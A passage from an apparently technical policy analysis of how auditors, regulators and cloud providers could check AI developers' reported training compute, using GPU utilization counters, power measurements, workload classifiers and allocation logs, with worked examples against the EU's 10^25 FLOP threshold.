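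The averages are even less informative about a single cluster. If final runs take a tenth of a company's compute, it could be using a tenth of every cluster for them, or all of one cluster and none of nine others of the same size. Developers have good reason to concentrate a large run in one place, because its chips must exchange data constantly. Epoch bases its estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. If OpenAI trained the model there, the project share at that site may have been close to 100% for months, while the company used about 10% of its total R&D compute for final runs. The project share would have been zero at a site that only served ChatGPT users.

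Applying the average to one cluster can therefore overestimate or underestimate the compute that went into the final model. With the earlier active share of 0.9 and utilization of 0.4, a project share of 9.6% gives about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the 16,384 H100s rented for 90 days. If the developer had rented the cluster only to serve users, the auditor would be looking for a model that doesn't exist. If the cluster had been used for a single training run, the true figure would be about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a report of a tenth of that would look normal.

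## What utilization counters and power meters add

An auditor could ask the cloud provider to measure utilization and the active share on the rented chips, instead of taking them from other companies' training runs. Accelerators have built-in counters that track how busy their parts are, and a meter on the power supply shows how much energy they use. The best counters give a close estimate of the number of operations the chips executed. Power readings are much less precise, but a meter outside the computer doesn't depend on hardware or software that the customer controls.

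### What "100% busy" means

Common monitoring tools report GPU utilization as a share of time. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of a sampling period of up to a second during which at least one kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, was executing. A single kernel that uses a small part of the chip for the whole period therefore gives a reading of 100%. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) points out that the metric doesn't measure how well kernels use the chip's resources.

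A GPU's utilization counter can read far higher than its model FLOP utilization. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained language models on six types of GPU, one chip at a time, in almost 3,000 runs. They varied the batch size, which is the number of texts the chip processes at once, from 1 to 128. The counter on AMD's MI210 read 100% at every batch size, while the chip's average model FLOP utilization rose from 1.2% to 44.3%. On the Nvidia chips, the counter read 40% to 55% at a batch size of one, when model FLOP utilization was below 1%. At small batch sizes, a chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, but the counter includes that time because a kernel is still running.

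Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software offers more specific counters, which NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines. A GPU contains many processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and each SM has tensor cores, which multiply matrices.

| Counter | What it measures | Why a high value can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Time when at least one kernel is running | Most of the chip may be idle |
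| SM activity | Time when the SMs have work assigned, averaged over all of them | Work that is waiting for data counts as active |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles when the tensor cores are active | It includes repeated and wasted operations |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles when data moves to or from the chip's memory | The chip may be doing few calculations |

NVIDIA says that SM activity of at least 80% is necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip. Tensor activity is the best of the four measures for counting operations, because matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in a language model.

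### From tensor activity to operations

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, who work at NVIDIA, estimate a chip's utilization from two readings:

Estimated utilization = tensor activity × (clock frequency / maximum clock frequency)

A chip lowers its clock frequency, the number of cycles per second, when it gets too hot or uses too much power. It then performs fewer operations per second even if its tensor cores are active in every cycle. In an example from NVIDIA, a test program keeps an A100's tensor cores active for about 93% of cycles but reaches only 253 trillion FLOP/s, or 81% of the 16-bit peak. A clock running at 87% of its maximum would explain the difference.

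Pedersen and colleagues tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, using H100s and the newer GB200. The estimates were usually one to three percentage points too high because chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, which the counter includes. With a correction for this padding, at least 95% of the estimates for each chip and number format were within two percentage points of the true value.

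Real training jobs are harder to check, because the developer's own software may miscount. Pedersen and colleagues compared utilization figures from the training software with those from the counters for 608 jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. Average utilization was 25.1% according to the software and 25.0% according to the counters, but the two figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. The correlation between them was 0.53, and it rose to 0.78 when they excluded 82 jobs for which the software had used a wrong formula.

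In one of those jobs, the software reported 54% and the counters showed 26%. The model compressed its data before passing them to its experts, but the software counted operations as if the data were still full size. Correcting this lowered the software's figure to 18%, a third of the original. The counter reading was about 40% above the corrected figure, but it was close enough to reveal the error. Counters could presumably also help reveal a formula that leaves operations out, which would make a developer's report too low.

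Recomputation causes a similar difference. For a model that generates images and video, the software reported 26% utilization and the counters showed 34%. The software had left out the repeated forward passes, and including them raised its figure to 33%. The European Commission's rule allows developers to leave recomputation out of their reports. An auditor who used the counter reading to check such a report would expect a total about 30% too high.

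The study also found low utilization in ordinary work. Nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 13.6%, and training on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. In another job, on 256 H100s, someone had left a debugging option on, and removing it raised the counter-based estimate by a factor of 2.5. These figures come from routine monitoring, so they are less likely than developers' published figures to favor successful runs. They are further evidence against a utilization floor of 20% or 30%.

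### A lower ceiling

Counters can settle some cases that billing records leave open. The 3,000 H100s rented for 90 days in an earlier example have a ceiling of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Suppose the counters show average utilization of 30% over the whole rental, including idle time. The chips then executed about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, so the provider can establish, without assuming a utilization rate, that the customer can't have crossed the threshold on them with 16-bit training.

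An average of 50% would mean 1.15 × 10^25 executed operations, but it would not prove that the customer had trained a model above the threshold. If all the work was training that repeated every forward pass once, only 8.6 × 10^24 of those operations were required, because the rest were repeats. The customer might also have trained two smaller models or served users for part of the time. NVIDIA notes that the counters give averages over an interval and don't identify which program caused the activity, so the measured total is only an upper bound for any one model.

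The provider also needs to know the number format, because tensor activity measures the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are in use, regardless of format. On the 3,000 H100s, a reading of 30% means 6.9 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits but 1.4 × 10^25 at 8 bits. Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect in a training run on 6,144 GPUs that sometimes switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers alone. The estimated utilization rose after these switches, although the chips were performing about as many operations per second as before.

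### Who can read the counters

Reading these counters requires administrator rights on the machine. The software described in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, for example, runs inside each machine it monitors. A customer that rents whole machines may control what runs on them and could refuse to install the software or interfere with it. Virtualization can also limit access to counters. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes a counter for accumulated energy that is available on a machine without virtualization but not through the hypervisor, the software that providers use to run several customers' systems on one computer.

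NVIDIA says the H100's confidential computing mode disables all performance counters because an attacker could use them to learn about the protected work. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also list profiling tools as unsupported in a related mode that protects a whole group of GPUs. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use confidential computing to prove something about their work, but turning it on may deprive the provider of its best measure of executed operations.

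Unlike billing records, which exist for every rental, counter readings exist only if someone collected them while the chips were running and then kept them. A regulator that doubts a report a year later may have no readings to check it against.

### Why one power reading fits many operation counts

The provider, or an outside inspector, can measure electricity without any software on the customer's machine. Avellar and Grunewald would let providers estimate compute from power when they cannot measure utilization. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how much such a measurement can prove when the operator of the chips may be hiding work. Their model of a chip's energy use is:

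Energy = cost per operation × operations + overhead

A power meter shows only the total of a chip's overhead and the energy its operations use. The overhead is the energy the chip would use even if it calculated nothing, including current leakage and cooling. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage, where the data are stored and the values of the numbers. Switching bits between 0 and 1 uses energy, so multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers.

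Suppose an A100 averages 300 watts for an hour and 80 of those watts are overhead. The other 220 watts come to 792,000 joules. If each operation uses 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the chip performed 7.2 × 10^17 operations, or 64% of its 16-bit peak. If each uses 2.2 picojoules, it performed half as many, or 32%. Both are realistic levels of hardware utilization, and the same power reading is consistent with either.

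### The measured cost of an operation

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used per operation on an A100 by multiplying matrices of a fixed size, so the exact number of operations was known. They tried every combination of five number formats, six kinds of input values and two ways of storing the data. The energy ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers with a pattern that made as many bits as possible switch.

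The number format accounts for most of this range. Energy use varied by a factor of 13.5 when only the format changed, by a factor of about 1.9 when only the values changed, and by about 4% when the data's storage location changed. Within the 16-bit format, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

The full range is probably wider, because the computing centre did not let users control the chip's clock. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the paper estimates from other sources that this could change the energy used by another factor of about 1.5. If that factor applied in full, the 16-bit range would span a factor of about three instead of two.

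The chip's overhead also varied, from 62.9 watts before any program had loaded to as much as 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5% error in the readings widens the range to about 60 to 101 watts.

### How much undeclared computation a meter can miss

In the paper's scenario, an operator declares some work and a verifier wants to know whether the chip did anything else. The verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in its declared format. The paper's bound is the most undeclared computation that is consistent with the energy reading, expressed as a fraction of the chip's peak capacity in that format over the same period.

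Two limits apply at once, and the bound is the smaller of them:

Energy limit = (h × (c_max − c_min) + o) / u

Time limit = (1 − h) × s

Here, h is the share of the chip's peak capacity that the declared work uses, and c_min and c_max are the lowest and highest possible energy use of a declared operation. The term o is the uncertainty in the overhead divided by the number of operations the chip could perform at peak. The lowest possible energy use of an undeclared operation is u, and s is the speed of the undeclared work's format relative to the declared one. More declared work loosens the energy limit, because the uncertainty about its energy use grows, but it leaves less time for other work. The final bound uses the value of h that makes it largest.

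The declared work in their main case uses 16-bit numbers, while any undeclared work could use 8-bit integers, which run twice as fast and cost at least 0.51 picojoules. That minimum is lower than the 0.786 picojoules above because it counts only the energy that an extra operation adds and leaves out the overhead. The largest bound occurs at h = 0.42:

Energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

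Time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

Even with the number format confirmed, the meter cannot rule out undeclared work equal to up to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run faster than 16-bit ones. According to the paper, 8-bit integers are unsuitable for pre-training a frontier model. If the undeclared work must use 16-bit numbers, the bound falls to 66%.

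The bound may overstate the danger because it assumes the least favorable value for every uncertain quantity, and real workloads may never reach all of those values at once. But a test on the same type of chip confirmed that a large amount of undeclared computation can go undetected.

The authors then add assumptions one at a time and keep all the earlier ones:

| Added assumption | What changes | Bound |
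|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit format | Its cost is between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and measures its cost | The uncertainty in that cost falls to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles one of two measured examples | Its minimum cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout | The uncertainty in the overhead falls from 41 to 31 watts | 0.059 |

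The fall to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed. If the verifier re-runs the work at a different speed, the voltage and therefore the energy use may differ, and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use. They also assume the figure of 0.05 picojoules, based on three more A100s whose energy use matched the first chip's to within 2% to 3%. Chips from another vendor could differ more. At 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

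The next assumption, about work the verifier can't see, lowers the bound by the largest proportion. The paper's case study measured part of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, in two configurations that processed ordinary text using mostly 8-bit integers. Each operation used about five times as much energy as in the most efficient synthetic case, so the same unexplained energy would allow far fewer operations. The paper doesn't claim that all useful work takes this much energy. Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from the overhead, and measuring the overhead directly could reduce the bound to 0.030.

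All these figures apply to a single chip of one model. The energy readings also came from the chip's own counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. An external meter would include power-conversion losses and cooling energy, which would add to the uncertainty. The paper doesn't offer a version for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to spread work over many chips.

The 16,384 H100s rented for 90 days could have performed at most 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. If the same shares applied to them, a share of 0.34 would leave room for roughly 4.3 × 10^25 undeclared FLOP, and a share of 0.059 would leave room for roughly 7.4 × 10^24. Only the lower figure is below the EU's threshold, and it holds only if every assumption in the table is true.

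The bound is also harder to apply to a cloud customer than to the operator in the paper. A report on one model doesn't cover every job the customer ran on the rented chips, so the verifier would first need a complete list of those jobs, as the stricter form of compute accounting requires.

### What a power reading means for a floor

The measurements of energy per operation suggest how far power readings could help an auditor set a floor on the compute used, although Kimpson and colleagues don't use them this way. If the overhead is known, an auditor can subtract it from the total energy and divide the rest by the energy per operation to get the number of operations. The measured values range from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, so the result is uncertain by a factor of about 25. Knowing that the work used 16-bit numbers reduces this to a factor of about two. Both factors slightly understate the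 uncertainty, because Kimpson and colleagues divided the chip's total energy by its operations, so their values already include some overhead. Removing it would lower the smallest values proportionally more and widen the ranges.

For a safe minimum, the auditor should assume the highest overhead and the highest energy per operation. An A100 that averages 300 watts then has at least 199 watts left for operations. At 2.19 picojoules each, that is enough for 91 trillion operations per second, or 29% of the chip's 16-bit peak. This figure looks much more useful than the 11% from xAI because it comes from the chips in question and already accounts for idle time.

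But the calculation is valid only for the kind of kernel measured, which does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it reads. The A100 in Enskat and Wiesner's experiments drew an average of 189 watts at a batch size of one. The same method would give a minimum utilization of 13% of the 16-bit peak, but the actual figure was 0.4%. The average includes runs with 32-bit numbers, so the highest energy figure for a 16-bit operation may be too low here. Even at 19.5 picojoules per operation, the minimum would be 1.4%. Most of the energy presumably went into moving data, and the auditor would have mistaken it for arithmetic.

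The same doubt applies to the language model that Kimpson and colleagues measured. In one of its two configurations, an operation used 3.21 picojoules. That is above the range for 16-bit matrix multiplication, even though most of the operations used the 8-bit format, which needs less energy. An auditor who assumed a maximum of 2.19 picojoules per operation would have overestimated the number of operations by almost half.

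The estimate could be much more accurate if the developer disclosed the number format and batch size. Enskat and Wiesner found that utilization predicts a chip's power to within about 10% on average, and to within about 1% once those two details are fixed. On the A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts, so at a reading of 300 watts, a 10% error would correspond to nearly seven points of utilization and a 1% error to less than one. Enskat and Wiesner measured these errors on the same runs they used to fit the relationship, and each run used only one GPU. A large cluster also spends energy on communication between chips, so an auditor would need to calibrate the estimate on the developer's own training job.

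That would give a minimum for the operations the chips executed, but not for those used to train the reported model. Kimpson and colleagues use only the total energy and leave open whether changes in power over time could reveal what kind of work the chips were doing.

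## Matching the type and timing of work to a claimed training run

To set a floor for the project share, an auditor needs evidence of what the chips were working on, because a count of executed operations doesn't show whether any of them trained the reported model. A cloud provider can get some of this evidence without reading the customer's code. It can infer the type of work from technical measurements, and it can compare the developer's stated dates and cluster size with its own allocation logs, which list the machines each customer had and when.

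### Signs of a large training run

Workload classification works only if training uses a cluster differently from other work. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to have several recognizable features:

- tens of thousands of accelerators
- a fairly constant load
- regular patterns of traffic within and between nodes, which depend on how the developer divides the work
- little traffic with the internet

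Training a model and serving users produce different network traffic. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that gradients travel over the cluster's internal network, while outside traffic consists of occasional transfers such as downloading data or uploading saved models. A cluster that serves users receives requests and sends answers all day, and its load usually rises and falls with demand.

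Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a simple rule for classifying jobs. The provider sets thresholds for the total operations a job's hardware could perform, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between nodes. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training. Any other job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training". For total operations, they suggest a threshold of 10^24, a hundredth of the figure in President Biden's executive order, so that the rule also catches parts of a larger run.

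The thresholds are meant to avoid missing a training run, even if that means inspecting some innocent customers. Two of them depend only on the size and length of the rental, so 16,384 H100s used only to serve users for 90 days would count at least as "potentially training". That is acceptable for deciding whom to question, but a floor for the project share requires a method that rarely mistakes other work for training.

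### What 95% accuracy means

The workload classification result that Heim and colleagues cite comes from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released records of 3,430 jobs, with measurements of each GPU's utilization, memory use, temperature and power over time. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) divided each GPU's record into equal periods and gave a classifier the average or the variation for each period. The classifier identified the type of neural network with at least 95% accuracy, about five percentage points better than classifiers that saw only one continuous stretch of the record.

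The result doesn't show that a provider can distinguish training from serving, which is what a regulator would want to know. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, and the classifier had to tell apart 26 versions of ten network architectures, including several for images and two small language models.

The jobs also differ from commercial training. Tang and colleagues ran known networks themselves to label the records correctly. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers who create their data this way probably use more uniform software and datasets than real customers, and usually test few hardware configurations. The GPU part of the Supercloud had 448 V100s across 224 nodes, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s.

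The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU records. Weiss and colleagues split these records at random into a training set and a test set, and they don't describe any step to keep records from the same job in the same set. GPUs working on the same job do nearly the same work, so the classifier may have trained on near-copies of records in the test set.

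Heim and colleagues note that even a reliable 5% error rate could be too high for a provider that reports its customers to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each group. It would flag 19 of the 20 frontier training runs and 49 of the 980 other jobs, so 72% of the flagged jobs would not be frontier training runs.

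Errors within a single rental matter too. If 16,384 H100s served users for 90 days and a classifier wrongly labelled 5% of that time as training, an auditor would overcount training by about 1.8 million accelerator-hours. At 40% utilization, those hours would amount to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold.

### Tests on newer chips

Several studies from 2026 test whether a GPU is training at all, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second samples and mistook other work for training in 3.1% of cases. The largest machines had eight GPUs, so the study doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a cluster of thousands. An auditor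 who needs a lower bound on training compute could require more certainty before counting a sample as training. The classifier would then mislabel less other work as training but miss more real training.

Measurements from outside the computer can also identify the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, which changes the model's parameters and does not occur in inference. Power dips because the update mostly moves data and does little arithmetic.

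A provider could also check whether a cluster did only what the customer declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 while it was idle or running inference, and built a monitor that raises an alarm when the current looks different. The monitor detected all 188 periods in which training alternated with inference, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, 16,384 GPUs would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. The reference recordings must also cover everything the customer declares. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm stayed on almost continuously while the chip was idle.

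Changes in a data centre's power use over time can reveal training, even though its total energy use can't. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for a cycle of about one second, in which power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a facility without a large training run would cause about three false alarms daily. Combining the readings over a day reduced the risk of any false alarm to roughly one in a thousand.

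The method detects a regular cycle, which doesn't always come from training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a finished model can produce a similar cycle when it processes large batches of text. They also note that the method can't identify which training run a signal came from or measure the run's size. They have not yet tested it on measurements from a real cluster.

Accuracy falls in several of these studies when an operator disguises its training, so failing to find training is weaker evidence than finding it. The classifiers also don't identify which model is being trained, so if a developer trained five models on a cluster, all five would get the label "training". Classification could therefore support a minimum for the total time spent on training, but the time spent on the reported model could be much smaller.

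### Testing stated dates against allocation logs

The developer can narrow this down by saying when and where it trained the model. The EU's required documentation includes the training time, but a developer could presumably give a duration without dates, so an auditor may have to ask for the dates. Suppose the developer states that it used 4,096 H100s at a particular provider for 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May. Comparing this statement with the provider's allocation logs can lead to three results.

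If the dates fit and the customer had at least 4,096 H100s throughout the period, the training run could have taken place as described, but the chips could also have done something else. The match gives the auditor a separate ceiling for the claimed run, about 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits. A developer that reported 4 × 10^25 FLOP for this run would have made at least one false statement. If the reported figure is below the ceiling, the auditor can compare its share of the ceiling with the shares achieved in published training runs.

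The logs may instead show that no such allocation existed. If the customer had only 1,000 H100s until mid-April, its statement is false, and in the EU a developer can be fined for incorrect answers. But the logs don't show how much compute the model took. The developer may have started later with more chips, confused two models or named the wrong provider, so the true total could be higher or lower than the reported one.

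Finally, the provider may find that one large synchronized job filled the whole cluster for the stated period. Of the three results, only this one supports a floor for the project share, because it leaves little room for unrelated work and so raises the share for that period towards 1. Billing records can't show this, since they list machines rather than jobs. A developer that rents whole machines may also run its own scheduling software, and the job logs would then come from the developer. Heim and colleagues suggest measuring traffic between nodes, which can indicate that the nodes are working on the same job even if the provider can't tell what the job is.

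The logs must show how many chips the customer had each day as well as the total accelerator-hours. Suppose a developer says it trained on 4,096 H100s for 90 days, which comes to about 8.8 million accelerator-hours. Renting 16,384 H100s for 22.5 days gives the same total, so an invoice for the whole quarter would match the developer's statement in either case. A daily record would show if the customer had rented the larger cluster, which would contradict the stated cluster size.

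### A false split between serving and training

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a false statement that traffic data could expose. A developer says that 80% of its data centre serves users and 20% trains models, when the whole facility is working on one large training run.

In a rented cluster of 16,384 H100s, this statement would mean that about 13,100 chips serve users and 3,300 train. The serving chips should exchange data with users and within the groups that run each copy of the model. They would not need to exchange gradients with the training chips. If synchronized traffic connected all 16,384 chips throughout the rental, the stated split would be false. The developer could also mean that the whole cluster serves users 80% of the time and trains on 18 of the 90 days. The auditor has to know which split the developer means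 before looking for a contradiction.

The provider can monitor these connections in a rented cluster. The developer in the original example owns its data centre, so Petrie and Aarne suggest secure hardware that reports which chips are connected. Even those reports would not show whether two training runs a month apart belonged to the same model.

For that, they propose a secure processor on each chip that counts operations and attaches a list of the counts to any data the chip sends. The receiving chip adds these counts to its own list, with a separate entry for each source to prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total could reach 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000.

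A finished model would then come with a record of the operations that could have contributed to it. The total would still be an upper bound, because a chip's count can include earlier work that had no effect on the model. Data from outside would need an auditor's explanation or a long delay, since it could contain the results of another training run. Petrie and Aarne describe this as a design that still has to be developed, so an auditor can't use it to check a past rental.

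### Training across accounts and providers

A provider's logs cover only its own chips. If a developer trained its model at two providers, a missing allocation at one of them doesn't disprove the developer's dates, and a job that filled a cluster at one would account for only part of the training compute. That part can still support a minimum estimate of the total, because work done elsewhere only adds to it.

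Seferis and Fist set out what providers would need in order to connect the parts:

- records of each job's hardware, duration and network traffic
- verified customer identities, so that several accounts can be traced to one developer
- shared reports of large jobs, sent to other providers or a central body, possibly with identifiers in place of company names
- a threshold for operations per second as well as for the total
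- measurements of the data that simultaneous jobs exchange with each other

Their method adds up potential training jobs that a customer runs one after another. It adds up simultaneous jobs only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. Heim and colleagues note that providers already meter traffic into and out of a cluster, which can help show whether outside machines took part in a training run.

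The rate threshold keeps a short rental from escaping notice. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a customer below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Training a model with 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1,070 H100s running at their full 16-bit speed. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, it would take only about 107, so the method would flag a very large number of customers.

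Seferis and Fist base their argument on assumptions about what providers can record and don't test the method on real customer data. They think the main obstacle to sharing reports is political, because different countries would have to agree on a procedure. The method also depends on large data exchanges between parts of a training run that happen at the same time. If developers learn to train large models with almost no such exchange, the method will need to change.

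A flag from this method is a reason to inspect a customer, but it doesn't show that the customer trained a large model. For example, the combined ceiling for all of AllenAI's Olmo 3 jobs is above the EU's threshold, although none of the models came close to it.

### Innocent explanations after a match

Even if synchronized training filled a cluster for 90 days, the developer may have trained three models for 30 days each. Or it may have abandoned one version after 60 days and trained the final model in the remaining 30. The Commission's rule may let the developer leave the abandoned version out of its report.

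A gap in activity doesn't reliably show that a new model's training has started, because a restart after a fault can look the same, and large runs such as Llama 3's restart many times. The length of the training cycle could help, since Kimpson and colleagues note that it depends on the model's size, the batch size and how the developer divides the work. If the cycle is the same before and after a gap, a restart is more likely. But a developer can change the batch size during a run, and two models of the same design can have identical cycles.

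Restarts can also inflate the hours matched to a training run. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a language model for Cantonese, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for one stage of reinforcement learning, or 2,472 including failed attempts. An auditor who attributed all 2,472 hours to the successful run would overstate its hours by 46%.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to identify because much of it looks like serving. The model has to write new answers after each update, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that writing took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long. The load is also uneven. In one step, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the writing phase. A classifier that looks for steady load and regular gradient exchanges could miss most of this work.

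According to *CTRL* (2026), existing systems either switch the same chips between writing answers and updating the model, or use a separate pool of chips for each task. Suppose a developer uses 80% of its chips to write answers and 20% to update the model. A classifier could mistake this for the 80/20 split between serving and training in Petrie and Aarne's example, even though all the chips are working on one model. Under Erben and colleagues' proposed test, the written answers count towards training compute because they depend on the model's current state. Outside traffic might help a provider tell the two cases apart, since the answers go to the chips that update the model instead of to users. But a model that practises using websites during training would also produce outside traffic.

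## Which assumptions would make a gap count against the developer

The developer in the earlier example rents 16,384 H100s for 90 days and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its model, about 7% of the ceiling of 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. To prove that the reported figure is too low, an auditor has to rule out every honest way of arriving at it. The auditor can't do this with the rental record alone, but can by combining it with the right facts about the chips and the job they ran.

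### Why 7% is unremarkable

At the three companies with estimates, final training runs took about 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending. If the chips averaged 35% of their peak speed over those runs, as they did for Llama 3.1 405B, the final runs would amount to 3.5% to 8% of the ceiling:

0.10 × 0.35 = 3.5%

0.23 × 0.35 ≈ 8%

The reported 7% lies inside this range, so an auditor who knew only the bill and the reported figure would have no reason to doubt the developer.

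The range is rough because, as Epoch AI cautions, a share of spending isn't a share of operations.

The upper end of the range is also too high. It uses MiniMax's 23% share, which comes from an estimate that assumed about 23% utilization. At 35% utilization, the same training would have taken fewer hours, so MiniMax's share would have been about 15% and the upper end would be 5% of the ceiling instead of 8%. Compared with that 5%, the developer in the example reports slightly more than expected.

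An auditor can easily create false suspicion by treating an average as a minimum. If the auditor used the default-utilization method of Avellar and Grunewald with a default of 35%, this customer's total would be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost five times the reported figure. But that total includes everything the customer might have done on the chips, not just the one model that the reported figure covers.

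### Adding floors one at a time

Suppose the provider's logs show that a single job ran on all 16,384 chips for 60 of the 90 days. The most the chips could have computed in that time is:

1.26 × 10^26 × 60/90 = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This doesn't yet contradict the developer, because the job may have trained a different model. The auditor next establishes that the job trained the reported model throughout. The reported figure then implies that the chips averaged 10.7% of their peak over the 60 days (9 × 10^24 / 8.4 × 10^25). That is very low for a large training run, but the auditor still can't set a minimum above zero for the model's training compute without a minimum for utilization.

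With a floor of 25%, averaged over the whole 60 days, the minimum becomes:

8.4 × 10^25 × 0.25 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The reported figure is now impossible, because the minimum is 2.3 times as high. That gap is far more than the 30% error that the European Commission allows, and the minimum puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The auditor doesn't need to know what happened in the other 30 days, since any further training could only raise the total.

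The best evidence for the 25% utilization figure would come from measurements of the chips. Suppose the provider recorded their tensor-core activity and clock speed, and the readings show that over the 60 days they executed a third of the operations they could have executed at peak. If the developer's software repeated every forward pass once, the chips executed four operations for every three that the training required, and utilization was 25%. If they repeated one operation for every two required, utilization was 22%, and the minimum of 1.9 × 10^25 would still contradict the report.

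A floor of 25% taken from other companies' training runs would be much weaker. The table shows the minimum for several values, each applied to the same 60 days.

| Average utilization | Source of the value | Minimum (FLOP) | Conclusion about a report of 9 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.9 × 10^25 | Too low, and outside the permitted error |
| 25% | Floor in the example | 2.1 × 10^25 | Too low, and outside the permitted error |
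| 13.6% | Nine large jobs at NVIDIA | 1.14 × 10^25 | Too low, but within the permitted error |
| 11% | xAI, according to a leaked memo | 9.2 × 10^24 | Too low by less than 3% |
| 10.7% | Break-even point | 9.0 × 10^24 | No contradiction |

The floor the auditor needs depends on the accusation. A floor above 10.7% would show that the reported figure is below the true one, a floor of 11.9% would show that the model reached the EU's threshold, and a floor of 13.9% would show that the report is outside the Commission's margin. The NVIDIA figure falls between the last two, so it would put the model over the threshold even though the developer's estimate was accurate enough to comply with the guidelines.

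If the 25% floor covers only the time when the chips were training, the auditor also has to allow for interruptions. One published run was productive for about 44% of its duration. Applying that share lowers the floor to 11%, which almost eliminates the contradiction.

The same happens if the job included work that the counting rule leaves out. Suppose the developer abandoned a version after 30 days and trained the final model in the other 30. The minimum at 25% utilization is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the reported figure but within the permitted error. If the job had both the interruptions and the abandoned version, the minimum falls to 4.6 × 10^24, and the developer's figure is possible without relying on the permitted error.

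### Who could establish each assumption

The cloud provider can supply most of the facts about the hardware, but it usually can't say which model a job produced.

| Assumption | Who could establish it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The customer had 16,384 H100s throughout | Cloud provider | Allocation logs and bills |
| One job filled the cluster for 60 days | Cloud provider | Job logs, or traffic between all the nodes |
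| The job trained the reported model | Developer, or an auditor with access to its records | Training logs and saved versions of the model |
| The chips executed at least a third of their peak | Cloud provider, if it recorded the counters at the time | Tensor activity and clock speed |
| At most a quarter of those operations were repeats | Developer, or an auditor who can see its software | Memory settings and code |
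| The counting rule includes all the work in the job | Regulator, using the developer's breakdown | The rule and a list of exclusions |

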